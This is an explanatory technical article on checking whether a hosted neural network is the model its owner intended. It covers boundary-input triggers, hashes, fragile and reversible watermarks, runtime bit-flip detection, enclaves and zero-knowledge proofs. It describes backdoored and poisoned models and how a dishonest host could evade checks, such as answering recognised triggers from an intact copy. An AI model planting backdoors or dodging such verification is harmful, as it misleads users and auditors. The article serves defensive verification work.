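# Checking that a neural network has not been altered, with and without access to its weights

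## What integrity verification asks, and the two stages at which access matters

A neural network computes its answers using its weights, a long list of numbers set by training. The people who train a network often do not run it themselves. They upload the weights to a cloud platform, which answers queries through an API, an interface that takes in an input and sends back an output. The target model is the network in the state its owner intended, and the served model is the one that actually answers queries. Integrity verification means checking whether the served model is still the target model.

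*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes integrity as a trained network running as its designers intended, so that users can rely on it. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) defines an attack as any action on the weights not taken by the network's creator or operator. Taken literally, this definition excludes a hosting company, which operates the network, when it shrinks a customer's network to save money. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) counts such a company as a possible attacker. Its approach is more useful for anyone who rents servers, because it treats any change the owner did not make as a breach, whatever the motive and however small the effect. *VerIDeep* acknowledges that its test cannot tell an attack from a benign update, so an owner who updates the network has to prepare a new test.

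### A different question from ownership

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on detecting stolen networks, where the aim is the opposite, to recognise a copy even after the thief has pruned, retrained or compressed it. A watermark is a mark that the developer builds into the network. A robust watermark has to survive those changes, while a fragile one, used to check integrity, should break at the slightest change. A fingerprint is a set of inputs and recorded answers that identifies a network without modifying it, and researchers use the word in both theft detection and integrity checking.

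Ownership checks and integrity checks call for different test inputs. *IPGuard* (2019), an ownership scheme, avoids inputs that lie on the decision boundary, where a classifier is tied between classes, because their labels do not survive later processing of the network. An integrity check needs such labels, because a change in them shows that the network was altered. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) still treats choosing the right distance from the boundary as a fundamental difficulty, since an ownership fingerprint must match altered copies but not a network that somebody else trained independently. An ownership test therefore cannot double as an integrity test, because it should still recognise the network after compression, and so a match does not show whether anyone compressed it.

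Gao and colleagues describe a semi-fragile design by Yuan and co-workers that detects backdoors but tolerates pruning and quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits). Whether this tolerance is desirable depends on the contract, since a customer who pays for the full-precision network would want to know if it had been quantized.

### The parties and the alterations

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four parties. The developer trains the network, and the hosting provider runs it. A reseller or broker may sell access to it without seeing the weights, and the user sends queries and pays for them. The developer normally keeps a trusted reference copy of the target model. A broker or user often has no such copy and must rely on someone else to supply the correct outputs. The weights can change on the way to the platform or in storage there, or the provider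 can alter them.

A network can be altered in several ways. A backdoor, or trojan, changes the network's answer only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. In He and colleagues' illustration, a face-recognition network names one particular man whenever the person in the photograph wears a certain pair of glasses. Poisoning by fine-tuning continues the training on malicious examples. He and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign classifier so that it misread stop signs but kept its accuracy on the rest. A provider may also compress the network to save storage and computation. When He and colleagues compressed an image classifier to a quarter of its size, it lost less than four percentage points of accuracy. Substitution replaces the network with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists a smaller model of the same family, a quantized version, a model of another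 family and a fine-tuned variant as substitutes, so this category overlaps with compression and fine-tuning.

Alterations to a network may not be noticeable in ordinary use. For example, Le Merrer and Trédan examined a trojaned face-recognition network whose makers reported an average accuracy loss of only 2.35% on the original test data.

There is evidence that model substitution happens in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known language models, through 187 academic papers that had used them. They then audited 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint matching a different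 model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that results from three services are weak evidence about the other 14.

A reseller's gateway may also send only a fraction of its traffic to the cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call this "dilution" and use "substitution" only for replacement on every request. Dilution is harder to catch because a short test may happen to reach only the genuine model.

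### What the verifier can reach, and when

A verifier may have different levels of access to a model. With write access, the verifier can change the weights, which is necessary for schemes that hide a mark in them. With read access, the verifier can inspect every weight and compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight or input value changed slightly. Without access to the weights, the verifier sees only outputs. These may be a probability vector, which gives the model's probability for every class, or a top-1 label, which is the class the model ranks first. A language model returns tokens, the word fragments that make up its text, and usually draws them at random, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question.

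Here, white-box access means access to the weights, and so to gradients through them. Black-box access means only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Other papers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and the training pipeline in white-box access, and adds a grey-box level for a company that has a deployed model's logs and prompts but not its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also uses three levels, and specifies how much background information about the system goes with each. Le Merrer and Trédan use a stricter definition of black-box access, in which the model returns a top-1 label without probabilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

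Most of the schemes have two stages that can require completely different access, so even with the terms defined, a whole scheme can't always be labeled white-box or black-box. At the trigger generation stage, someone prepares a set of inputs and records the target model's answers to them. The inputs and answers together form the trigger set, which is unrelated to the trigger that sets off a backdoor. At the verification stage, someone sends those inputs to the served model and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

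Gao and colleagues sort twenty schemes this way. Three need only queries at both stages, and seven need the weights at both. The other ten, including He and colleagues' Sensitive-Samples, need the weights to generate the triggers but only queries to run the test. Gao and colleagues found no scheme that combined black-box generation with white-box detection. That combination seems to have little appeal, since a verifier who can read the served weights has little use for triggers.

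The label "black-box" can mislead for the group of ten, because making their triggers requires the weights. The label is fair for an owner, who has the weights anyway, but a broker who has never seen them cannot make the triggers and has to trust whoever does. Wang and colleagues therefore specify that their own scheme is black-box both when the fingerprint is designed and when the model is checked.

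Audits of language models have the same split. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only returned text from the provider, but the auditor must run the advertised model locally to compute how surprising each answer is, so the method cannot be used on models whose weights the auditor cannot get. The gateway audit by Zhang and colleagues requires no weights at either stage, but it does require a trusted endpoint serving the genuine model, where the auditor can collect reference answers.

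### Why inputs near the boundary reveal small changes

A classifier with two weights, w = (2, −1), computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). A logistic function turns the score into a probability for class A, and the classifier answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two or more classes tie as the most likely; here it is the line where the score is zero. Now somebody lowers the first weight from 2 to 1.8.

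| Input | Score before | Score after | Probability of A before | Probability of A after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 5.4 | 0.998 | 0.996 | A both times |
| (1, 1.9) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | A, then B |

The score of (3, 0) fell by 0.6 and that of (1, 1.9) by only 0.2, because (3, 0) has the larger first coordinate. But the score of (3, 0) would have had to fall by six units to change the label, so a verifier who receives only labels would notice nothing. The score of (1, 1.9) started a tenth of a unit from the tie and crossed it. Gao and colleagues find that published schemes choose triggers by these two criteria: some use inputs close to the boundary, some use inputs whose outputs change a lot when the weights change, and a few combine both.

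A boundary input can still fail to reveal a change. If the first weight rises to 2.2 instead, (1, 1.9) scores 0.3 and keeps its label. But (1, 2.1), just across the boundary, goes from −0.1 to 0.1, so its label changes. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) recommends inputs on both sides of the boundary because nobody knows beforehand which way it will shift.

The problem is worse if someone doubles both weights, to (4, −2). The boundary does not move, so every possible input keeps its label. Le Merrer and Trédan call two models distinguishable in the black-box setting only if some input gets different labels from them, so by that definition no number of queries will separate the doubled network from the original. Comparing probabilities would reveal the change (0.525 becomes 0.550 for the second input), and so would comparing hashes, which are short digests of the stored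 weights.

Real networks have curved boundaries and far more weights, but the choice of inputs matters there too. Le Merrer and Trédan compared four ways of picking 100 trigger inputs for three small networks that classify handwritten digits. Verification always relied on labels alone, but the four methods used different knowledge to produce the triggers. Ordinary test images did badly, with fewer than 2% changing label after quantization, fine-tuning, the removal of small weights or the insertion of a watermark. Images nudged just over the boundary using gradients did best on average, and on one network 86% of them changed label after the watermarking. Test images whose labels had already changed under small random changes to the weights did very well on one network and much worse on another.

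Surprisingly, the method that came second overall requires knowing only the size of the input. It uses images of random black and white pixels. On a trojaned network, 45.6% of these images changed label, compared with 5.2% of ordinary test images. The proposed explanation is that training constrains the decision boundary near real data but lets it shift elsewhere. If so, access to the weights at setup helps a good deal but is not essential.

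All of these methods have a limit. Zeroing the weights below 0.003 in one network did not change its accuracy, and no test image could be found that changed label. Zeroing those below 0.004 changed the accuracy slightly, but the triggers did not detect the change.

### One mismatch, and how many triggers

The usual decision rule is strict: if a single trigger gets a label other than the recorded one, the served model is not the target model. For a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same input the same answer, the rule raises no false alarms. A pass is weaker evidence. Let p be the probability that an alteration flips the label of one trigger, and suppose that n triggers flip independently of one another. The chance that none of them flips is (1 − p)^n, so the test detects the alteration with probability

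1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each trigger has probability p = 0.5 of exposing an altered model, seven triggers detect the alteration with probability 1 − 1/128, or 99.2%. With p = 0.01, it takes 459 triggers to reach 99%. (Le Merrer and Trédan print 6 and 458, each one too low.) If a gateway sends only a random tenth of its queries to the altered model, p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the verifier needs 90 queries instead of seven.

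The formula assumes that triggers are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate the chance of detection. Triggers close together on the boundary tend to flip together or not at all, which makes detection less likely than the formula predicts. Triggers that complement one another can make it more likely. For example, He and colleagues detected a compressed network 50.29% of the time with one Sensitive-Sample and 84.68% of the time with two, where independence predicts 75.3%. The formula also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the triggers. A provider who can may answer them from an intact copy and use the altered one for all other queries, which is why Wang and colleagues want verification queries to look like ordinary ones.

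For sampled text the one-mismatch rule fails altogether. Honest hosts set different temperatures (a control on how random the output is), penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own default prompts, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* therefore allows for a range of legitimate settings. It first adjusts for any shift that affects the entire batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that remain atypical of the advertised model. This makes the verdict less certain. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method caught the main substitute in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and the request settings. It also raised a false alarm in 6.9% of simulated audits of one honest endpoint.

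Honest hosts can also run different versions of the same network. In their live gateway audit, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 because of real differences in quantization and low-level code. Whether those differences breach integrity depends on what each provider had promised to serve.

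## Checks that read the weights: hashes, reversible watermarking and NeuNAC

The simplest check on a network's integrity uses a hash of its weights. The developer runs the weight file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. Anyone who later holds a copy can run the same function and compare the digests. If they match, the copy is identical to the developer's file, bit for bit.

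SHA-256 mixes every bit of the file into every bit of the digest, so flipping a single bit in a file of many gigabytes changes about half of the digest's bits. A random alteration has a 1 in 2^256 chance of leaving the digest unchanged, and nobody has found a way to construct two files with the same digest. The digest doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so it also reveals alterations like Le Merrer and Trédan's zeroing of very small weights, which no test image exposed.

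The same strictness causes unnecessary alarms. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the digest changes. Editing a comment in the file also changes the digest, and the survey by Gao and colleagues lists tolerance of such edits among the special requirements of integrity checks for networks. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) add in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* that the calculation needs adjusting for each software framework. Hashing the weight values in an agreed order, instead of the file, prevents alarms about comments and formats, but not about swapped neurons.

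The verifier also needs a digest that nobody has tampered with. An intruder who can alter the weights in storage can often replace a digest stored beside them. Developers can guard against this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check, or with a message authentication code (MAC), a digest computed with a secret key. Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) object in *DeepiSign-G* that signatures are hard to manage, because every new model needs its own, someone must store and distribute them, and if one goes missing the user can no longer tell whether the model is intact.

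A fragile watermark stores the check data inside the weights, so it needs no separate file. But writing a digest into the weights changes them, and the digest then no longer matches.

### Guan and colleagues' removable mark

Embedding a digest in the weights it was computed from changes those weights, so they no longer match the digest. *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (Guan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by making the watermark removable. The verifier reads the digest out of the weights, restores the original weights exactly, then hashes them and compares the result with the digest.

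The method needs a host sequence, the list of weights that will carry the mark, and these should be weights that matter little. To find them, Guan and colleagues borrow from pruning, the practice of deleting the least useful parts of a network to make it smaller. They work on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces one channel of output. They feed a set of validation images through the network, average each channel's output to one number per image, and sort the numbers into bins. If a share p_r of the images falls into bin r, the channel's entropy is

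H = −Σ p_r log p_r.

If a channel's responses to 100 images are sorted into four bins, 25 images in each bin gives an entropy of 2 bits, while 97 in one bin and one in each of the others gives only 0.24 bits. The second channel responds in nearly the same way to every image, so it does little to distinguish them, and its filter's weights can hold the watermark.

The embedding method comes from work on digital images and needs whole numbers, but weights are fractions. Guan and colleagues therefore take two neighbouring digits from each weight and treat them as a whole number. They never use the first non-zero digit, since changing it would alter the weight too much. They give the number the weight's sign and add 128, so that every result is positive. In their experiments they used the second and third significant digits, so 0.01734 gives 73 + 128 = 201.

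Histogram shifting hides the bits. The embedder counts how often each whole number occurs and finds the most frequent one (the peak) and a larger number that never occurs (the valley). It adds one to every number strictly between the two, so that no number is now exactly one above the peak. It can then hide one bit in each number at the peak by leaving that number unchanged for a 0 or adding one for a 1. In the following made-up example, the peak is 201, the valley is 205, and the bits to hide are 1 and 0.

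| Weight before | Whole number before | Whole number after | Weight after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01714 | 199 | 199 | 0.01714 | Below the peak, unchanged |
| 0.01734 | 201 | 202 | 0.01744 | Carries a 1 |
| 0.02758 | 203 | 204 | 0.02768 | Shifted to make room |
| 0.03731 | 201 | 201 | 0.03731 | Carries a 0 |
| 0.01792 | 207 | 207 | 0.01792 | Above the valley, unchanged |

To extract the mark, the verifier reads each 202 as a 1 and each 201 as a 0, then subtracts one from every number from 202 to 205, which returns all five weights to their original values. The embedder stores the settings the verifier needs, such as the list of channels and the position of the digits, in the last binary digits of the layer's weights. It saves the digits that these settings overwrite at the start of the mark, so the verifier can restore them too.

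Only numbers at the histogram's peak carry bits, and a sharper peak gives more room, so the method picks the pair of digits whose histogram has the lowest entropy. Guan and colleagues embedded marks of 88,474 bits in single layers of VGG19 and ResNet152, two large image classifiers, and 5,530 bits in a layer of the more compact DenseNet121. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits, less than 0.3% of the larger mark.

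They measured how marking affected accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. ResNet152 scored 85.9% without a mark and between 85.7% and 86.0% with one. The paper's abstract gives the effect as less than half a percentage point, but MobileNet, a network built for phones, fell from 76.8% to 76.2% with marks in three layers. After extraction, all five networks matched their originals exactly, so a user who runs the restored network loses no accuracy. The restored copy no longer has a mark, so a later check needs the marked file.

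In the full protocol, Alice hashes her network, embeds the digest in it and uploads the marked file. Bob downloads the file, extracts the digest, restores the original weights and hashes them. If the digests differ, the file has changed. Guan and colleagues tested this on ResNet152, with the digest in its last convolutional layer, and report that they detected every modification they made, wherever it was in the network.

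Guan and colleagues base their security argument on the difficulty of finding two networks with the same digest, but an attacker doesn't need to find any. Mallory, the attacker in their example, can download the marked network, remove the mark, insert a backdoor, hash the result and embed the new digest by the published method. The two digests Bob compares will then match. Guan and colleagues mention encrypting the mark, but if every downloader needs the same key to read it, Mallory can get the key too. Alice can prevent the attack by embedding a signature, which would easily fit, instead of a bare digest. *Audio Signal Authentication and Integrity Protection* (Botta, Cavagnino and Marra, 2026) makes a similar repair to a fragile watermark for audio files, replacing its hash functions with MACs to make it secure.

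### NeuNAC's mark in a secret transform domain

Two of those three researchers had earlier helped design NeuNAC (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021), a watermark intended for neural networks in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars and surveillance. It permanently alters the weights, and its protection depends on a secret.

The check bits of a fragile mark have to depend on the rest of the weights in a way that an attacker cannot recompute. Gao and colleagues discuss two naive designs that fail this requirement. In the first, the owner sets the last bit of every weight to 1. Most alterations would disturb this pattern, but an attacker can change the network and then set all the last bits back to 1. In the second, the owner copies the leading half of each weight into its trailing half, and an attacker can change both halves to match.

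NeuNAC divides the weights into blocks and applies a linear transform to each. The transform replaces the weights in a block with an equal number of weighted sums, called coefficients, from which one can recover the original weights. NeuNAC uses the Karhunen-Loève transform, which is built from the statistics of a chosen dataset. Unlike the Fourier transform, which is the same for everyone, a transform built from private data can stay private.

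The embedder puts the mark, which contains a digest of the block, into the coefficients. Because the network stores weights rather than coefficients, the embedder must find weights whose coefficients contain the right bits, changing only the weights' least significant bits. NeuNAC searches for these weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. To verify a network, the owner splits it into the same blocks, applies the secret transform and checks the bits; if a block has the wrong bits, it has changed. An intruder who doesn't know the transform cannot work out which least significant bits would make an altered block pass.

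*DeepiSign-G* works in a similar way but uses a simpler transform, the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which makes the effect of a change easy to calculate. For a block of four weights, each coefficient is half the sum of the weights with some signs reversed. Changing one weight by 0.02 moves all four coefficients by 0.01, while changing one coefficient by 0.01 to hide a bit moves each weight by only 0.005. Hiding a bit therefore does little damage to any single weight, and a later change to any weight in the block can disturb the bit. The transform is public, so Abuadbba and colleagues use a secret key to assign weights to blocks at random and to choose which coefficients carry bits. They hid one bit in each of about 1% of the coefficients and report near-perfect detection of five kinds of attack on image classifiers and a film-review classifier.

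Neither reversible watermarking nor NeuNAC detects changes as reliably as a hash. According to Gao and colleagues' survey, NeuNAC misses some alterations, which they consider a serious weakness in a scheme with access to all the weights. A short mark in each block would explain such misses. If a block carries k check bits and a change scrambles them at random, all of them will still match with probability 2^−k. With eight bits per block, one altered block in 256 would pass. A change to two blocks would go undetected in both only once in 65,536 cases, so the main risk is from small, targeted edits. Smaller blocks locate damage more precisely but have less room for check bits.

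Researchers disagree on whether NeuNAC reduces a network's accuracy. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation*, describe it as causing no loss. A year later Gao and colleagues, including two of those three researchers, wrote that it does degrade performance. The two statements could both be true of different networks, because the effect of overwriting low-order bits depends on how many are overwritten and how deep the network is. In the 2023 experiments, a rival scheme that overwrote 12 bits of each weight lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a 50-layer network, by 0.31 percentage points. Overwriting 20 bits lowered ResNet50's accuracy by more than 15 points but barely affected LeNet, which has seven layers.

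### Locating and repairing damage

A single hash of the whole file can show that something has changed, but it can't show where or help restore the lost values. Researchers usually give these limits as the reason for preferring a watermark. Guan and colleagues left locating changes and restoring values to future work. Huang and colleagues later extended their method to locate changes by embedding a tree of hashes, one for each block of weights.

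The 2023 scheme goes further and aims to find and repair individual weights. Each weight in an ordinary network has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude, and 23 for the fraction, which holds the significant digits. Gao and colleagues protect the first 11 bits, which cover the sign, the order of magnitude and the first two bits of the fraction. They shuffle the weights of a layer with a secret key and arrange them in a ring. In each weight they then store 11 bits that combine its own protected bits with those of its predecessor and the key. (The paper gives eight here, but only 11 fits the 32-bit layout and the error rate it derives.) The last nine bits are a checksum of the rest of the weight.

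The checksum shows which weight is damaged, and the next weight in the ring holds the information needed to rebuild the damaged weight's protected bits. An altered weight passes both checks about once in a million cases.

A damaged weight can be repaired only if the next weight has survived. If an attacker overwrites a random fifth of a layer's weights, one in five damaged weights will be followed by another damaged weight, so 4% of the layer cannot be repaired. This fits the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who overwrote random weights in the first layer and found that the three larger networks recovered their performance as long as the damage stayed below 20%.

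With this method, 20 of every 32 bits no longer describe the original weight, and ResNet50's accuracy on small photographs dropped from 73.93% to 58.27%. Gao and colleagues raised it to 74.01% by adjusting the 12th bit of each weight in the direction that reduced the network's errors. However, they kept an adjustment only if it raised accuracy on the same test set they used to report the result, so the recovery is probably somewhat overstated.

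A developer can also locate damage by hashing the network in blocks, and the digests of 1,000 blocks take up only 32 kilobytes. Anyone with a reference copy can repair the damage by installing that copy again, without any loss of accuracy. The watermark is useful where neither the digests nor a reference copy is available, for instance on a device without a network connection. It can also carry other information. *DeepiSign-G* can store a record of the training data and authorised changes inside the model, so that the record travels with it. But the user still needs a secret key to read the mark, and having to distribute that key safely brings back part of the burden of using signatures.

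### Checking weights while the network runs

Checking a hash when a computer loads the network does not detect later changes to the weights. Heat, age and radiation can flip bits in memory, and an attacker can flip them with RowHammer, which reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. To detect such changes, two designs from 2026 put check data into the weights.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, repair flipped bits. They first flip bits in one layer at a time to find the most sensitive layers. They then protect the leading bits of the weights in those layers with an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits that a decoder can use to reconstruct damaged ones. They use a secret key to place the extra bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, so these need no additional memory. The stronger of their two codes can correct 12 errors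 in a group of 127 bits. The key also scatters neighbouring weights across different groups, because an attacker might concentrate flips on one group.

In one test, an attack of 500 chosen flips reduced a ten-class image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, about chance, and the decoder restored it to 94.9%. Another attack cut the score of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a general knowledge test from 70% to 37%, and the decoder restored it to 70%. These results assume that the errors hit the protected layers and not the layers that hold the extra bits. The method can protect at most about 48% of a model. Unlike a fragile watermark, the hidden bits survive ordinary fine-tuning.

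*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) detects tampering with a quantized language model's weights between the memory and the chip. Rounding leaves some choice about the last bit of each weight, and SILK uses this choice to write a keyed 36-bit check into every group of 512 weights. Writing the check alters the weights being checked, a problem that Guan and colleagues solved with a removable mark. SILK solves it by having each check cover the leading bits of its own group and the last bits of the previous group, so a group's last bits are checked only after they have been set. A separate 128-bit tag closes each run of 32 groups so that every bit is covered.

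The chip may start calculating with a group once later checks have confirmed it, but it releases no results until the tag has also matched. The embedded checks raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by less than 0.4% on average in the main set of models tested. In tests of the circuit design, reading all the weights of a small language model took 0.41% longer than without protection, compared with 1.95% longer for a conventional design using MACs.

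Qi and colleagues trust the chip and the software that embeds the checks, and they explicitly exclude harmful models installed by an authorised party. Whoever controls the chip and the keys can rely on SILK, but that party's customers learn nothing from it, because the party could embed valid checks in any model.

### Why these checks fail for hosted models

All the methods so far require the verifier to have the weights in use, which customers of a hosted model don't have. *SEAL* (2025), an ownership scheme for language models, points out that companies usually offer commercial models as black-box APIs, which conflicts with white-box verification. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors also typically have no control over how the provider samples answers or keeps its internal logs.

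A company that rents a server can often download the model it uploaded and hash it, but a matching hash shows only that the stored file is intact. A dishonest provider can keep a clean copy of the target model on disk and answer queries with a quantized or backdoored one. If the verifier asks for the file or its digest, the provider can supply either from the clean copy. For a published model, the provider could even copy the digest from the developer's website.

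A more careful verifier could send a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number together with the weights. The provider then cannot reuse an old answer and must have the file available. This proves that the provider has the target model, but not that it answers queries with it. Asking for the watermark doesn't help, since the provider can present a clean copy with the watermark intact. Keeping that copy takes only some disk space, while serving a smaller model saves computation on every query. A provider that uses a smaller model for only some queries already runs the genuine one for the rest, so it has the weights available for the check.

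*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* allows for providers that serve the wrong model unintentionally. Such a provider could hand over the correct file while a misconfigured server runs another. Gao and colleagues mention that even someone who can look inside a cloud platform may find both the original model and an altered copy, and that it is hard to tell which is which. A signed digest would show whether a given file is the original, but not which file answers the queries.

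Anyone who receives the weights for an integrity check can also run the model without paying for it, or sell it. North Carolina State University (2025), in announcing a defence against attacks that reconstruct a network's weights, describes networks as valuable intellectual property because of the computation, expert labour and private data that go into them. A developer with thousands of customers therefore cannot give them all the weights to check.

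Disclosing the weights also helps attackers. They can compute gradients and use them to adjust an image's pixels until the network's answer is wrong. Attackers can also find such images by only querying the network, but they generally need many more attempts. Knowing the weights also makes it easier to choose which bits to flip in memory. Rahaman and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the sensitive weights and the error-correcting code can cause more errors in those weights than the code can correct.

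An independent auditor could inspect the weights under a confidentiality agreement, which would limit both risks. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would still have to establish that the inspected file is the one in use, both during the visit and afterwards.

Users and resellers usually lack a reference copy, and some watermarking schemes don't involve them in checking the network. In MPAI's *Neural Network Watermarking*, a document from a standards body, the owner has a fragile mark inserted, distributes the network to customers and later checks its integrity. Customers need the key to check a keyed mark themselves. They cannot rely on the provider to check it, because a provider that has the key can put a valid mark on an altered network.

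Publishing the weights removes some of these obstacles. The table compares a published model running on someone else's servers with a model that the verifier runs on its own machine.

| Obstacle | Kind | Published model, hosted by others | Verifier runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider will not hand over the file | Commercial | Gone, since anyone can download it | Gone |
| The file shown may not be the file served | Technical | Remains | Gone, since the verifier loads the file it has hashed |
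| Disclosure gives away the asset | Commercial | Gone | Gone, since the verifier already has the weights |
| Disclosure makes attacks easier | Technical | The developer has already accepted the risk | The developer has already accepted the risk |
| The verifier has no trusted digest or key | Organisational | Gone if the developer publishes a signed digest | Remains until the developer supplies one |

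*DeepiSign-G* assumes the situation in the last column, where a vendor trains the model and the customer runs it on its own premises, checking it there before and during use. That customer can verify the file with a signed digest, and runtime checks like SILK's can guard the weights in memory. When the model runs on somebody else's servers, the customer lacks evidence that the answers came from the verified file. Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs of computation are meant to provide that evidence without revealing the weights.

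## Checking hosted weights without seeing them: attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can give customers evidence about which weights it is using without revealing them. With attested hardware, the model runs on a processor that signs a hash of what it loads, using a key the provider is not supposed to be able to access. With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider sends a mathematical proof with each answer. Both methods link the weights to the computation that produced the answers, which a hash of a stored file does not do.

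### From the weights to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a section of a computer that the processor shields from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Intel and AMD build enclaves into server processors, and Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of a neural network's arithmetic. According to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, detects tampering with it, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The measurement is a hash, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip's manufacturer. Checking this signed measurement from a distance is called remote attestation.

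Basic attestation misses the weights, because the hardware takes its measurement at launch and the server reads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in enclaves, closes this gap as follows:

1. Tinfoil splits the weight files into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of hashes until a single 32-byte root hash remains.
2. It writes the root hash into the start-up settings of the enclave's operating system.
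3. At launch, the processor measures the firmware, the operating system and these settings, and signs a report.
4. When the server loads the weights, the operating system checks every block against the root hash and returns an error if one does not match.
5. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurements with published values, and sends its queries over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

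The last step matters because a provider could run an enclave that passes attestation but answer queries from another machine. If the attestation report also covers the key for the encrypted connection, the other machine cannot take the enclave's place.

Anyone can check a public model's root hash by downloading the weights and recomputing it. With a private model, users can see that the hash has stayed the same, but they depend on the owner to tell them which hash is correct. To keep the weights from the host as well, the owner can encrypt them and release the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the hashed disk image for Kimi K2, an open model of 554 GB. Checking every block makes loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but adds no further overhead once the weights are in GPU memory.

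*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a more direct design, in which the enclave hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the hash together with a fresh random number. The enclave that signs the hash also runs the model, so the signature is evidence that the weights are in use and not merely stored.

Someone has to compare the report with the expected values. The model developer Cohere offers two ways to do this for its encrypted service. On AMD machines, software on the customer's side checks the evidence. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service checks it and issues a signed result, so the customer relies on Intel for the check as well as the chip.

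### What the hardware's signature depends on

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the user's trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through memory traffic or timing, for example). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the list of approved measurements must be up to date. Otherwise, a user could accept an old software version with a known flaw.

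In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device costs under $1,000 to build, and the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation and run a model with no protection. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the server. This seriously limits a remote intruder but not a hosting company, which owns the machines and is the party the customer wants to check. Attestation therefore protects customers better against a reseller who rents enclaves in somebody else's data centre than against the data centre's operator.

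A genuine report describes the software only at launch, so it does not reveal an intruder who later exploits a bug in that software. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the measurement does not cover its optional storage volumes, and an attacker could restore an older copy of one. The measurement also identifies a program without showing what it does. If the approved server code forwarded every tenth query to a cheaper model outside the enclave, all the hashes would still match. To find out what the program does, somebody has to read the code, or at least the published source from which others can rebuild it.

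Protection slows the models only slightly if the provider configures the system well. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on Nvidia's B200 GPUs and found that protection cut throughput by about 1–3%. With standard software, the loss was 30–40%, mainly because each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In their simulation of one step of text generation, sending 181 separate instructions made the protected run take 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Recording the whole step and submitting it at once reduced the ratio to 1.04. Both work for a company in this business, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection is secure. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two language models.

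### How a proof ties an answer to committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a hosted model, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but hides them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The user sends a prompt, and the provider returns an answer and a proof. The user then checks the proof using the model's public architecture, the prompt, the answer and the commitment. The check passes if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes that architecture produce the answer from the prompt. The user doesn't need the weights or a trusted chip.

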